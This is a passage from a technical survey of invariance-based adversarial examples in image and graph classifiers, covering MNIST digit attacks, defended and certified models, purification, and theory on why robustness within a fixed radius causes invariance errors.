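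Others can test a new model without recruiting people to label images, however, because Tramèr and colleagues released the code for both attacks, along with ready-made examples and people's labels. Rauter and colleagues, for instance, tested their models on 100 of the hand-made digits. Making more of those is harder because the pixel editor is not public.

### Bounded changes to photographs

The digit attack does not transfer easily to photographs, where the nearest image of another class is usually far away in pixel distance. A person can still find small changes that alter what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird, a change of only 19 in the ℓ2 norm. To automate such changes, they suggested using a partly robust model as a guide, since earlier work had used one to interpolate between classes of small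 colour photographs.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) applied this approach to ImageNet and tested the results on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Their program repeatedly adjusts a photograph to lower an adversarially trained network's score for the correct class, or to raise its score for a chosen one. It scales the total change back whenever it exceeds the allowed ℓ2 distance. The largest distance in their main tests was 30, which equals shifting each of the image's 150,528 values by about 0.08. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising an object, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

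The evaluators saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine animal categories. At a distance of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. Changes guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect. The 90% figure overstates how often the photographs gained a new meaning, because evaluators who couldn't recognise an image still had to choose an animal, and their wrong guesses were counted. Tests that aimed for a specific animal are better evidence. In those, people picked the intended animal about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the intended animal, a method similar to the ℓ∞ attack on digits, did not work at any distance up to 30.

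These pictures meet two of the three conditions for a bounded invariance-based example: the change is bounded, and people see another class. They generally fail the third, that the model's answer stays the same, because the program was also changing the answer of the network that guided the search. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as large a change as a second network of the same kind to be equally disrupted, so over that range the network is too sensitive compared with people. The pictures would reveal excessive invariance in a model that gave constant answers within a distance of 30, but the guiding network's training had covered only a distance of 3.

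In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) also used a robust model to generate label-changing images, starting from the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They needed these images during training, when asking people for labels would have been too slow and expensive, so they used the model's own predictions as labels. This may be useful for training, but it cannot reveal invariance-based errors, because the model's predictions can never disagree with labels taken from them.

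### An oracle that needs no people

Graphs offer another way to avoid human labelling. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and links. An attack may add or remove a limited number of links, which is an ℓ0 bound. People make poor oracles here because they cannot tell a node's class by looking at a large graph.

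Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated graphs by a random process whose probabilities they knew, so they could calculate any node's most probable class before and after an attack and use that class as the oracle. Their graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not, so nodes averaged about three links to their own class and fewer than one to the other. The attack linked a node to several members of the other class.

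When the features alone allowed 68% accuracy and the links raised it to 92%, adding one link changed the correct class of 9.1% of the nodes. Adding three links changed it for 46.8%, and adding two more links than the node already had changed it for 99.4%. When the features were nearly sufficient for classification, even this largest attack changed the correct class of only 9.1% of the nodes. The usual attack budgets for graphs therefore include many changes that a good classifier should respond to.

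Gosch and colleagues use "over-robustness" to mean a model's failure to change its prediction when the correct class changes. Their definition has the same structure as that of a bounded invariance-based example. They measured how much of a model's apparent robustness was over-robustness. In one setting, where the features were less informative than in the example above, the share was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph classifier. All the graph neural networks they tested showed over-robustness.

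The calculated oracle is exact only for graphs from a known random process, and no such oracle exists for Cora-ML, a real citation network. Gosch and colleagues found that at least half of the predictions for nodes with a single link stayed the same after more than ten changes to the links. They suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but could not measure this directly.

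## Defences against norm-bounded attacks that fail on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues score an undefended 18-layer ResNet and five defended models on robust accuracy and on agreement with human labels, the share of altered digits that a model labels as people now do. All six models label 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The agreement score covers only altered digits that people assigned to a new class, so a model that always kept the original label would score 0%.

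Two of the defences use adversarial training. ABS and Binary-ABS compare the input with generative models of each digit, and the sparse-Fourier defence is meant to undo changes to a few pixels. Each cell gives robust accuracy first and agreement second. For robust accuracy in the ℓ0 column, the attack could change up to 25 pixels.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
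| ℓ∞ adversarial training (ε = 0.3) | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
| ℓ2 adversarial training (ε = 2) | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| ℓ0 sparse-Fourier | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |

At ε = 0.4, Binary-ABS has the highest robust accuracy, 60%, but it agrees with people on only 8% of the digits whose meaning changed, the lowest rate of any model tested. Choosing a model by robust accuracy alone would therefore select the one that does worst on these digits. The undefended network agrees with people on 51% of them, although its robust accuracy is zero.

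An asterisk marks agreement on digits outside a defence's threat model, meaning the norm and radius it was designed for. For example, the ℓ∞ network was trained on changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, but a pixel that goes from black to white changes by 1. The ℓ2 network was trained within a radius of 2, but changing 25 pixels by more than 0.5 each gives an ℓ2 distance above 2.5. Tramèr and colleagues say that the asterisked results should not count as attacks on those defences. These results still show how often a model and people disagree, but they don't contradict the claims made for the defences.

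### Adversarial training

The ℓ∞ network was trained on attacks generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error and moves the image back inside the ball whenever it leaves. Within its training radius of 0.3, the network's robust accuracy was 92%, the highest in the table, but it gave the new label to none of the digits that had changed class within that radius.

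Part of the reason may be that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) compared a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks with an ordinary network that had no adversarial training but rounded every pixel to black or white. Under the paper's full set of attacks at ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy and the rounding network kept 64%. If adversarial training teaches a network something similar to rounding, the network will ignore faint strokes that people can see.

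Schott and colleagues also found that the protection from this training did not carry over to other norms. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the ℓ∞ network on half the digits, compared with nine pixels for the undefended network. So the ℓ∞ network is more sensitive than an undefended one to some changes of a few pixels, but it agrees with people less often (56% against 80%) when a few dozen changed pixels alter a digit's meaning.

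All the ℓ2 network's agreement scores have asterisks, so none breaks its stated guarantee. But its 27% agreement on the ℓ0 digits is the lowest in that column. Although it never trained on ℓ0 attacks, it resists them fairly well, with 40% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the three models they consider most robust to ℓ0 attacks (this one, Binary-ABS and the sparse-Fourier defence) also agree least with people on the ℓ0 digits.

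### ABS and Binary-ABS

Schott and colleagues wanted a model whose mistakes under attack would make sense to people. Their classifier, ABS (short for "analysis by synthesis"), has ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. The relevant part of a variational autoencoder is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. To classify an input, ABS does the following for each digit:

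1. It tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one that scores best.
2. It improves that code over 50 steps.
3. It scores the digit by how closely the resulting image matches the input, with a penalty for unusual codes.

The model answers with the digit that scores highest. Because the score depends on the squared distance between images, a small ℓ2 change to the input can change the score only by a limited amount. Schott and colleagues used this to prove that the prediction cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input, which averages 0.69 for ABS. Turning one black pixel white changes the image by more than that, so the proof covers few changes that could alter a digit's meaning.

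The smallest successful attacks on ABS often produced images that looked like something between two digits, as its designers had hoped. Such images show that the model tends to change its answer in sensible places, but not that it does so everywhere people do. On the ℓ0 digits, ABS agreed with people 58% of the time, the highest rate of any defended model but well below the undefended network's 80%. One possible reason is that ABS's score adds up pixel differences with equal weight, so the few pixels that turn a 3 into a 5 count no more than the same number of pixels elsewhere.

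Binary-ABS rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to its ten autoencoders. This rounding explains most of its ℓ∞ results, because it removes faint new strokes and restores dimmed old ones, as it would in any classifier. Only pixels that were already grey can cross the threshold of 0.5. Binary-ABS gave the new label to none of the digits altered at 0.3 and to 8% of those altered at 0.4.

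Rounding does not protect in this way against ℓ0 changes, which can turn a pixel all the way from black to white. Yet the smallest changes that Schott and colleagues found to fool Binary-ABS had a median size of 36 pixels, while the program that altered the digits changed their meaning with a median of 25. The two medians come from different sets of digits, but they suggest that the model often keeps its answer after a digit has changed enough for people to change theirs.

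ABS also lowers its confidence when no digit fits the input well. This helps with noise, but people can read the successful altered digits, and low confidence does not change which label the model ranks first.

### Repairing a digit that has really changed

The ℓ0 defence in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) tries to undo the changes to an image's pixels. It relies on the fact that most of the information in a typical image fits into a few frequency components, which is also why JPEG compression works. Changing a few pixels arbitrarily disturbs many of these components, so the algorithm tries to split an input into an image with only k large frequency components and an error confined to t pixels.

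The defence alternates between estimating the original image and estimating the attacker's error. To estimate the image, it subtracts its current estimate of the error from the input and keeps the k largest frequency components of the result. To estimate the error, it subtracts its current estimate of the image from the input and keeps the t largest pixel differences. After several rounds, it passes the repaired image to a classifier trained on similarly compressed images. Bafna and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about k and t, the repaired image is close to the compressed original whichever pixels the attacker chose.

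The repair can be very effective against ordinary attacks. In one experiment, corrupting 30 pixels reduced a network's accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the repair brought it back to 83.1%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined this defence and 12 others, using attacks designed for each one. In the table above, its robust accuracy is 45% when the attacker may change 25 pixels.

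A defence that repairs altered pixels makes a mistake if it restores a 3 after 20 changed pixels have turned it into a 5. The same image could be a damaged 3 or an undamaged 5, and when both fit the assumptions about frequency and damage, no repair method can distinguish them. The sparse-Fourier defence's labels matched people's on 38% of the ℓ0 digits. This is consistent with the repair often removing the meaningful change, but the score alone does not separate errors caused by the repair from errors caused by the classifier.

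### A certificate that guarantees errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained MNIST classifiers whose robustness they could prove. Their method builds on interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take. It starts by letting each pixel lie anywhere within ε of its original value, then works through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.1 and 0.3 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its value must lie between 2(0.1) − 0.6 = −0.4 and 2(0.3) − 0.4 = 0.2. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, as is common, the range becomes 0 to 0.2.

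At the last layer, the program calculates the smallest possible lead of the correct class's logit over each other logit. If all these leads are positive, no image in the ball can get a different label. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation ignores how units depend on one another. Early in training, they can be wide enough to make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues add a second calculation that works backwards from the output and gives tighter limits. Training then reduces the worst error that the limits allow.

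At ε = 0.4, their largest model had a verified error of 12.06% to 12.74%, depending on the training settings, compared with a previous best of 15.01%. Verified error is the share of test digits for which the program could not prove that the model keeps giving the original label under every allowed change. A 200-step PGD attack found errors on 9.5% to 10.4% of the digits, so the true worst-case error, judged by the original labels, lies between the attack error and the verified error.

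Tramèr and colleagues tested a pre-trained model of this kind, certified to have at least 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4, on all 100 digits that their program had altered within that radius. The model gave 96 of them their original label, which would normally count as 96% accuracy. Measured against people's labels, its accuracy was 63% (60% in the paper's introduction) on these digits and 12% on the 50 digits altered by hand.

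The certificate makes these errors unavoidable. For a digit x with label y, it guarantees that f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x. Suppose people give some x′ in that ball a different valid label, so that O(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}. The model still outputs y, so it is wrong at x′. This x′ meets all three conditions for a bounded invariance-based example, and finding it requires no knowledge of the model beyond its certificate. The certificate's proof is still mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge.

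This argument also gives a minimum share of digits with invariance-based examples. If the model has certificates for 87% of digits, and people's labels can change within the radius for 88%, at least 75% of digits must be in both groups (87 + 88 − 100), and each of these has an invariance-based example. The 75% is a rough estimate, because the 88% comes from only 50 digits altered by one author. But if the 88% is about right, a classifier that agreed with people everywhere would have a robust accuracy of at most 12% at this radius. Lowering the verified error from 15% to 12% would then mostly increase the number of digits with a guaranteed mistake nearby.

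The certified model's 63% is not comparable with the undefended network's 51%, because it includes digits that people still read as before, while the 51% covers only digits that changed class. About 37 of the 100 digits had changed, so a model that always gave the original label would also agree with people on about 63. The certified model departed from the original label only four times. If it agreed with people on 63 digits in total, it recognised at most two of the 37 changed ones, or about 5%, and if the correct total is 60, it recognised none.

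The result for the hand-made digits fits the same pattern. With 88% of the 50 digits changed, a model that always gave the original label would agree with people on the other six, which is exactly the 12% score reported. The model therefore need not have been guessing, although Tramèr and colleagues describe the score as no better than chance. Random guessing among ten digits would be expected to score 10%.

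### Increasing the training radius

The defended models in the table differ in many ways besides their robustness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained a series of networks with the same architecture and changed only the radius of the attacks used in training. For ℓ∞ attacks, the radii ranged from 0 to 0.4. For robustness to ℓ0 changes, they trained against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, with radii from 0 to 15.

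Robust accuracy increased with the radius, as intended:

| ℓ∞ training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The ℓ1 networks trained at radii of 5, 10 and 15 had robust accuracies of 41%, 59% and 65% against changes of up to 25 pixels. In both series, networks trained with larger radii agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended network.

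The excessive invariance extended further beyond the training radius than the protection against ordinary attacks did. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no robust accuracy at 0.3 and none at 0.4, yet it is more vulnerable than an undefended network to the invariance-based examples at both of those radii.

These two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the image. Robust accuracy counts a digit as an error if any change within the ball fools the network, whereas the altered digits are changed specifically towards another class. A network can change its answer too easily in some other direction and still not change it easily enough in that one. Training with a small radius therefore does not confine the invariance to that radius, although smaller radii did less damage in these tests.

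The series is better evidence that robustness training itself causes the loss of agreement than the comparison of published defences. But it still uses one simple dataset and the same small sets of altered digits.

### How much a few dozen digits can show

The agreement percentages in the first table closely match whole numbers of digits out of 55 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ∞ at 0.3 and 37 for ℓ∞ at 0.4. In the group of 21, one digit changes the percentage by almost five points, so the ℓ2 network's 5% there is a single digit.

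At ε = 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 19 of the 37 digits and Binary-ABS on 3. If the digits are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 34% to 68% for the undefended network and 2% to 22% for Binary-ABS. That difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, but many of the smaller differences could be. For example, ABS and the ℓ∞ network are one digit apart on the ℓ0 set, so they can't be ranked from these data. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the human labels.

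The undefended baseline's results changed between the two versions of the study, and this change matters more than sampling error. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues report that the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits at 0.3. The 2020 figures are 80% and 33%. By the 2019 figures, ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞ network (56%) did slightly better than the baseline on the ℓ0 digits, and no model could do worse than the baseline on the ℓ∞ digits. The 2020 statement that every defended model does worse than an undefended one therefore depends on which baseline figures one uses.

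A different undefended network may explain some of the change, but not all of it, because the scores of two defended models also rose on the ℓ∞ digits: ABS from 0% to 14% and the sparse-Fourier defence from 0% to 19%. But all the defended models' ℓ0 scores are identical in both papers. The low agreement of the most robust models is therefore better supported than the size of the gap between them and an undefended network.

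The 2020 table also counts two kinds of error as disagreement. If people now read a former 3 as a 5, a model that answers 3 has been too invariant, while a model that answers 8 has responded to the change but given the wrong label. The certified model's 96% match with the original labels shows that nearly all its errors were of the first kind. The undefended network mislabelled almost half of the changed digits at 0.4, but the table doesn't break down its errors by kind.

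Each column covers only the digits that people relabelled. Tramèr and colleagues note that a smaller change that alters a digit's meaning is less likely to alter a model's output. This makes the smaller change the stronger invariance-based attack, so the apparent improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 in several rows does not mean that larger changes are harmless.

### Smoothing, purification and detection

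The defences above were tested on digits that people relabelled. The conclusions below about three other common defences (randomized smoothing, input purification and out-of-distribution detection) are based on how those defences work, not on such tests.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard theorem. If the leading class has a probability of at least p_A under noise of standard deviation σ, and every other class has at most p_B, the answer is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

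R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The argument about the certified MNIST model also applies to smoothing. If people's label changes within R, the smoothed classifier must be wrong there. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 2.3. Turning 20 black pixels white is a change of about 4.5, and certifying that distance at the same σ would require p_A above 0.99999. Smoothing therefore does not guarantee an error on every altered digit, but adding noise to enlarge the radius makes such errors more likely. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have also extended smoothing to regions that reach further in some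 directions than in others. In principle, such a region could stay narrow in the directions that change an image's meaning, but designing it would require knowing those directions.

Purification tries to remove an attack before the classifier receives the image. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the input, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) explains that the result should stay fairly close to the attacked image because a nearby image is more likely to have the same label as the clean original. Invariance-based examples violate this assumption. If an attacker has changed a 3 into a 5, a purifier that turns it back into a 3 gives the classifier the wrong digit.

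If a purifier keeps the new 5, the classifier behind it still has to label the image, and an undefended classifier might well get it right. So purification, unlike a certificate, does not force an error. The amount of noise matters. For ordinary attacks, *Divide and Conquer* (2025) found that traces of the attack remained at a diffusion time of 0.2, while the meaning of the image began to change at 0.4. Its tables compare purifiers by standard and robust accuracy, neither of which would show whether a purifier undoes real changes in meaning.

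Purification methods from 2026 still aim to preserve meaning. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) uses more noise than earlier purifiers and adds a correction that keeps the result close to the original sample. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tries to minimise changes in meaning by using relationships between image patches. Both aims are sensible when the attacker has left the meaning unchanged, but once the attacker has changed it, staying close to the input is a different goal from recovering the original's meaning.

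*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies invariance in a standard ResNet-50 and an ℓ2 adversarially trained one without asking people for new labels. Its method searches for images that are as far as possible from a reference at a chosen layer but barely change the activation of one chosen unit. Because the search holds only that unit steady, rather than the classifier's whole decision, it does not measure agreement on altered digits.

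Out-of-distribution detectors reject inputs that look unlike the training data. They might catch many of the ℓ∞ digits, whose grey strokes and backgrounds are unusual for MNIST. The ℓ0 digits should be harder to catch. The program that made them favoured candidates that a generative model scored as plausible digits, so a detector that uses a similar model would probably accept them. Rejecting an altered digit avoids a wrong label, but a detector strict enough to reject every unusual shape would also reject legible handwriting.

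Other detectors examine the classifier's behaviour instead of the image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* evaluates one that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the logits shift too much, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. An attack reduced its detection rate to 0% by matching the logits of an unaltered image from another class and accounting for the noise. Invariance-based examples might pass this check without being optimised to do so, because the less a model responds to changes in its input, the more stable its logits are likely to be under noise, even when its answer is wrong.

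## Why robustness to a fixed radius can cause invariance errors

The digit classifier is certified to keep its answer within a radius that includes images people would label differently, so it must get those images wrong. Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a better radius would not solve the problem, because the usual training objective cannot rule out both kinds of adversarial example at once if the distance used in training does not match people's judgement. Other researchers blame the definition of robustness or the training methods, and some propose definitions under which the conflict disappears.

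### Radii below and above the nearest change of label

The argument depends on ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x another valid label. This size can differ between inputs. For example, on the number line with its true boundary at 0, ε* is 0.1 at −0.1 and 0.8 at 0.8.

Suppose the smallest change to x that makes people label it differently produces x₂, and some larger change produces x₁, which people still give the same label as x. If x is a 3, x₂ might be a 5 made by redrawing a few pixels, and x₁ might be the same 3 moved two pixels to the left. Now suppose we train a model to give the same answer for every input within a radius ε of x.

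- If ε is below ε*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball and the objective requires nothing of the model there. The model may get x₁ wrong, which would make it too sensitive.
- If ε is above ε*(x), x₂ lies inside the ball. A model that meets the objective gives x₂ the old label, so x₂ is an invariance-based adversarial example.

Any model that meets the objective at x with the larger radius must make an error. With the smaller radius, a model can avoid the error if it has learned from other images to classify x₁ correctly.

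A single radius also applies to inputs with very different values of ε*. On the number line, a radius of 0.4 is too large for −0.1, at four times its ε*, but is only half the ε* of 0.8. For many digits, ε* probably lies between 0.3 and 0.4, since hand-made changes succeeded far more often at 0.4 than at 0.3.

This argument does not explain why networks trained at radii below 0.1 also did worse than an undefended network on the altered digits, which had needed changes of 0.3 or 0.4, well outside those radii. The explanation must involve what the networks learn as well as the radius.

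### Equal sizes, different pictures

Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changes the image by 19 in the ℓ2 norm. They show the result beside a copy of the original with random noise of the same size, which they describe as imperceptible. They make a similar pair from a picture of a hermit crab, where replacing the crab with a strawberry changes the image by 22. A classifier should keep its label when noise is added and change it when the object is replaced, but any ℓ2 ball centered on the original that contains one of the two altered images also contains the other.

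The sizes can be equal because the ℓ2 norm does not depend on where the change is. A change with a norm of 19, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, shifts each value by about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. A change of the same size can instead shift every colour value in a 37-by-37-pixel patch by 0.3. The patch covers about 3% of the photograph, which can be enough to hide a small object. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect the problem in any image dataset with small objects.

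The ℓ∞ norm prevents an attacker from concentrating the change in this way, but the attacker can still arrange it in a pattern. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, whereas random noise of the same size has no meaning. ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains.

They conclude that enforcing robustness within a fixed ℓ2 radius necessarily makes a classifier either sensitive to the noise or insensitive to the new object. This is too strong, since a classifier could ignore the noise and still detect the pineapple, although no ℓ2 radius can require it to do both.

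### A distance that matches the oracle

A better distance might put the noise nearby and the pineapple far away. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, from every input x, all inputs with the same label are closer than all inputs with a different label:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

A distance that breaks this rule anywhere is misaligned. Their lemma states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere.

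The proof constructs a perfect classifier from an aligned distance, and vice versa. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They store one labelled image of each digit and give a new image the label of the closest stored image. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closest, because it is the only stored image with the same label. This nearest-neighbour classifier therefore labels every digit correctly from only ten examples. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise.

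The lemma suggests that a distance learned by a neural network will have errors, as classifiers do. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that learned measures of visual similarity are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

However, alignment is very hard to satisfy because it must hold from every point of a class, including points next to the boundary. On the number line, 0.1 is 4.9 away from 5, which has the same label, but only 0.2 away from −0.1, which has a different one. Ordinary distance is therefore misaligned even with this trivial oracle. The same is true of every norm and every oracle that uses at least two labels, because some pairs of inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close together, and at least one input in such a pair is farther from other members of its own class.

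Misalignment therefore cannot distinguish a hard task from an easy one, and it does not show that every useful radius causes errors. A fixed radius can work under the much weaker condition that, for each input of interest, the changes the model must ignore are smaller than ε*(x). Faint noise may well meet this condition, but moving a digit sideways often will not, because it can alter more pixels than turning a 3 into a 5.

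### Features that are too robust

The defended digit models are 99% accurate on ordinary test images, even though they ignore real changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an infinite number of them might not include the altered digits. Neither training nor testing would then penalise a model for getting those wrong.

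The certified model also keeps its answers stable around digits that it never saw in training. It must therefore rely on something that predicts the label in this dataset and survives large changes, but that people do not use to read digits. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature, and they construct a small task to show how one can arise. Each input has a hidden class z, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the following features:

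- x₁ equals z/2. The oracle reads the correct label from its sign.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of d further features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The number k sets how noisy the features other than x₁ are. It is large across all the inputs that the oracle can label. At k = 100, x₂ matches the correct label only 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. Preparing a dataset removes unusual inputs, which reduces k to 1 + α for some small α without changing what the label means. With α = 0.1, x₂ becomes a good predictor, matching the label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%.

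We can compare two classifiers on the cleaned data, assuming all its labels are correct. One uses the sign of x₁ and the other uses the sign of x₂.

| Largest change allowed to any feature (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy using x₁ | Robust accuracy using x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.49 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |

Since x₁ is either −0.5 or 0.5, a change just above 0.5 can reverse its sign, and with it the correct label. A change of 0.99 cannot reverse the sign of x₂, which is either −1 or 1. At a radius of 0.99, the classifier that uses x₂, the wrong feature, therefore has higher robust accuracy than the classifier that uses x₁, which is always right but has a robust accuracy of zero.

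An attacker can make the x₂ classifier wrong on every input. If the classifier is right at first, the attacker creates an invariance-based example by changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 and leaving x₂ alone. The classifier is already wrong on the other 4.5% of inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a real example. This count predicts the 8s in MNIST fairly well, but it should be a poor predictor in general, because people can write an 8 at any size and with thick or thin strokes. The count is also robust to an ℓ∞ change of 0.4, for the same reason that rounding the pixels is.

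The constructed task also suggests why training at a small radius might do harm. At a radius of 0.4, still below ε*, an attacker can reduce x₁ from 0.5 to 0.1 but x₂ only from 1 to 0.6. A training loss that rewards confident scores may then lead the model to give x₂ more weight, even though x₁ always indicates the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues do not test whether something similar happened to the digit networks.

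The paper also uses the d weak features to explain excessive sensitivity. An attacker can reverse their combined evidence by shifting all of them by a small amount, on the order of 1/√d. According to the paper, if a few labels are wrong at random, the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data relies on these features. That does not follow from the task as defined, because x₁ reveals z exactly and the labelling mistakes are random. The other features therefore add no information, and the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone. The paper mentions making x₁ hard to learn as an alternative, which would make the weak features useful to a classifier. This problem does not affect the result about x₂.

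### Separated classes and robust classifiers

The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance comes from the objective, which requires the original label throughout a ball of fixed size. It does not apply to every possible classifier, because one identical to the oracle would have no invariance-based examples, and no sensitivity-based ones among changes that preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless call the trade-off fundamental. Most arguments against a fundamental trade-off concern a related one, between robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered inputs.

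Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robust networks need not lose ordinary accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, and a subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Attack radius in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
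|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates, some with conflicting labels.

If inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class can label every input correctly and keep that label when the input moves by less than r. The moved input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

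Their experiments suggest that poor generalisation is part of the cause. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Its robust accuracy was 43.5% on the test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the highest robust accuracy in their comparison from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Reduced sensitivity alone may not be enough. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network less sensitive but also made its classes less distinct internally.

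None of this bounds ε*(x), because the distance between two data points does not limit how close either is to the true boundary. For example, the points −0.1 and 0.8 on the number line are 0.9 apart, so by the theorem, a robust classifier exists for any radius below 0.45. That classifier has its boundary halfway between the points, at 0.35. The true boundary is at 0, so the classifier mislabels everything between 0 and 0.35.

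In MNIST too, a digit's meaning can change over a smaller distance than the spacing between data points suggests. Half the smallest distance between classes is about 0.37, but hand-made changes of at most 0.3 changed the true label of 26% of digits. A classifier that met the theorem's guarantee around those digits would misclassify every altered version.

The measurements support part of the argument by Tramèr and colleagues. An overly robust model can fit its training data only if images of different classes are far apart, and Yang and colleagues show that they are. They remark that some dogs may look like cats, but that such pictures are mostly missing from standard datasets. They take this as evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible, whereas Tramèr and colleagues use it to explain why test accuracy fails to reveal excessive invariance. Yang and colleagues also warn that curated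 benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

### Leaving label-changing inputs out of the count

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) argues that the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from an inexact definition of adversarial changes. On this view, a change that alters the correct label is not adversarial, and a classifier should not be penalised for responding to it. The paper therefore counts an error only if the change is within ε, the oracle's label stays the same, and the classifier goes from the right answer to a wrong one.

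Under this definition, they prove that minimising ordinary error and adversarial error together gives a Bayes optimal classifier, one that chooses the most probable label for each input. Robustness therefore does not reduce accuracy, whatever weight it is given. The proof assumes that the oracle is Bayes optimal and that the model can represent any function.

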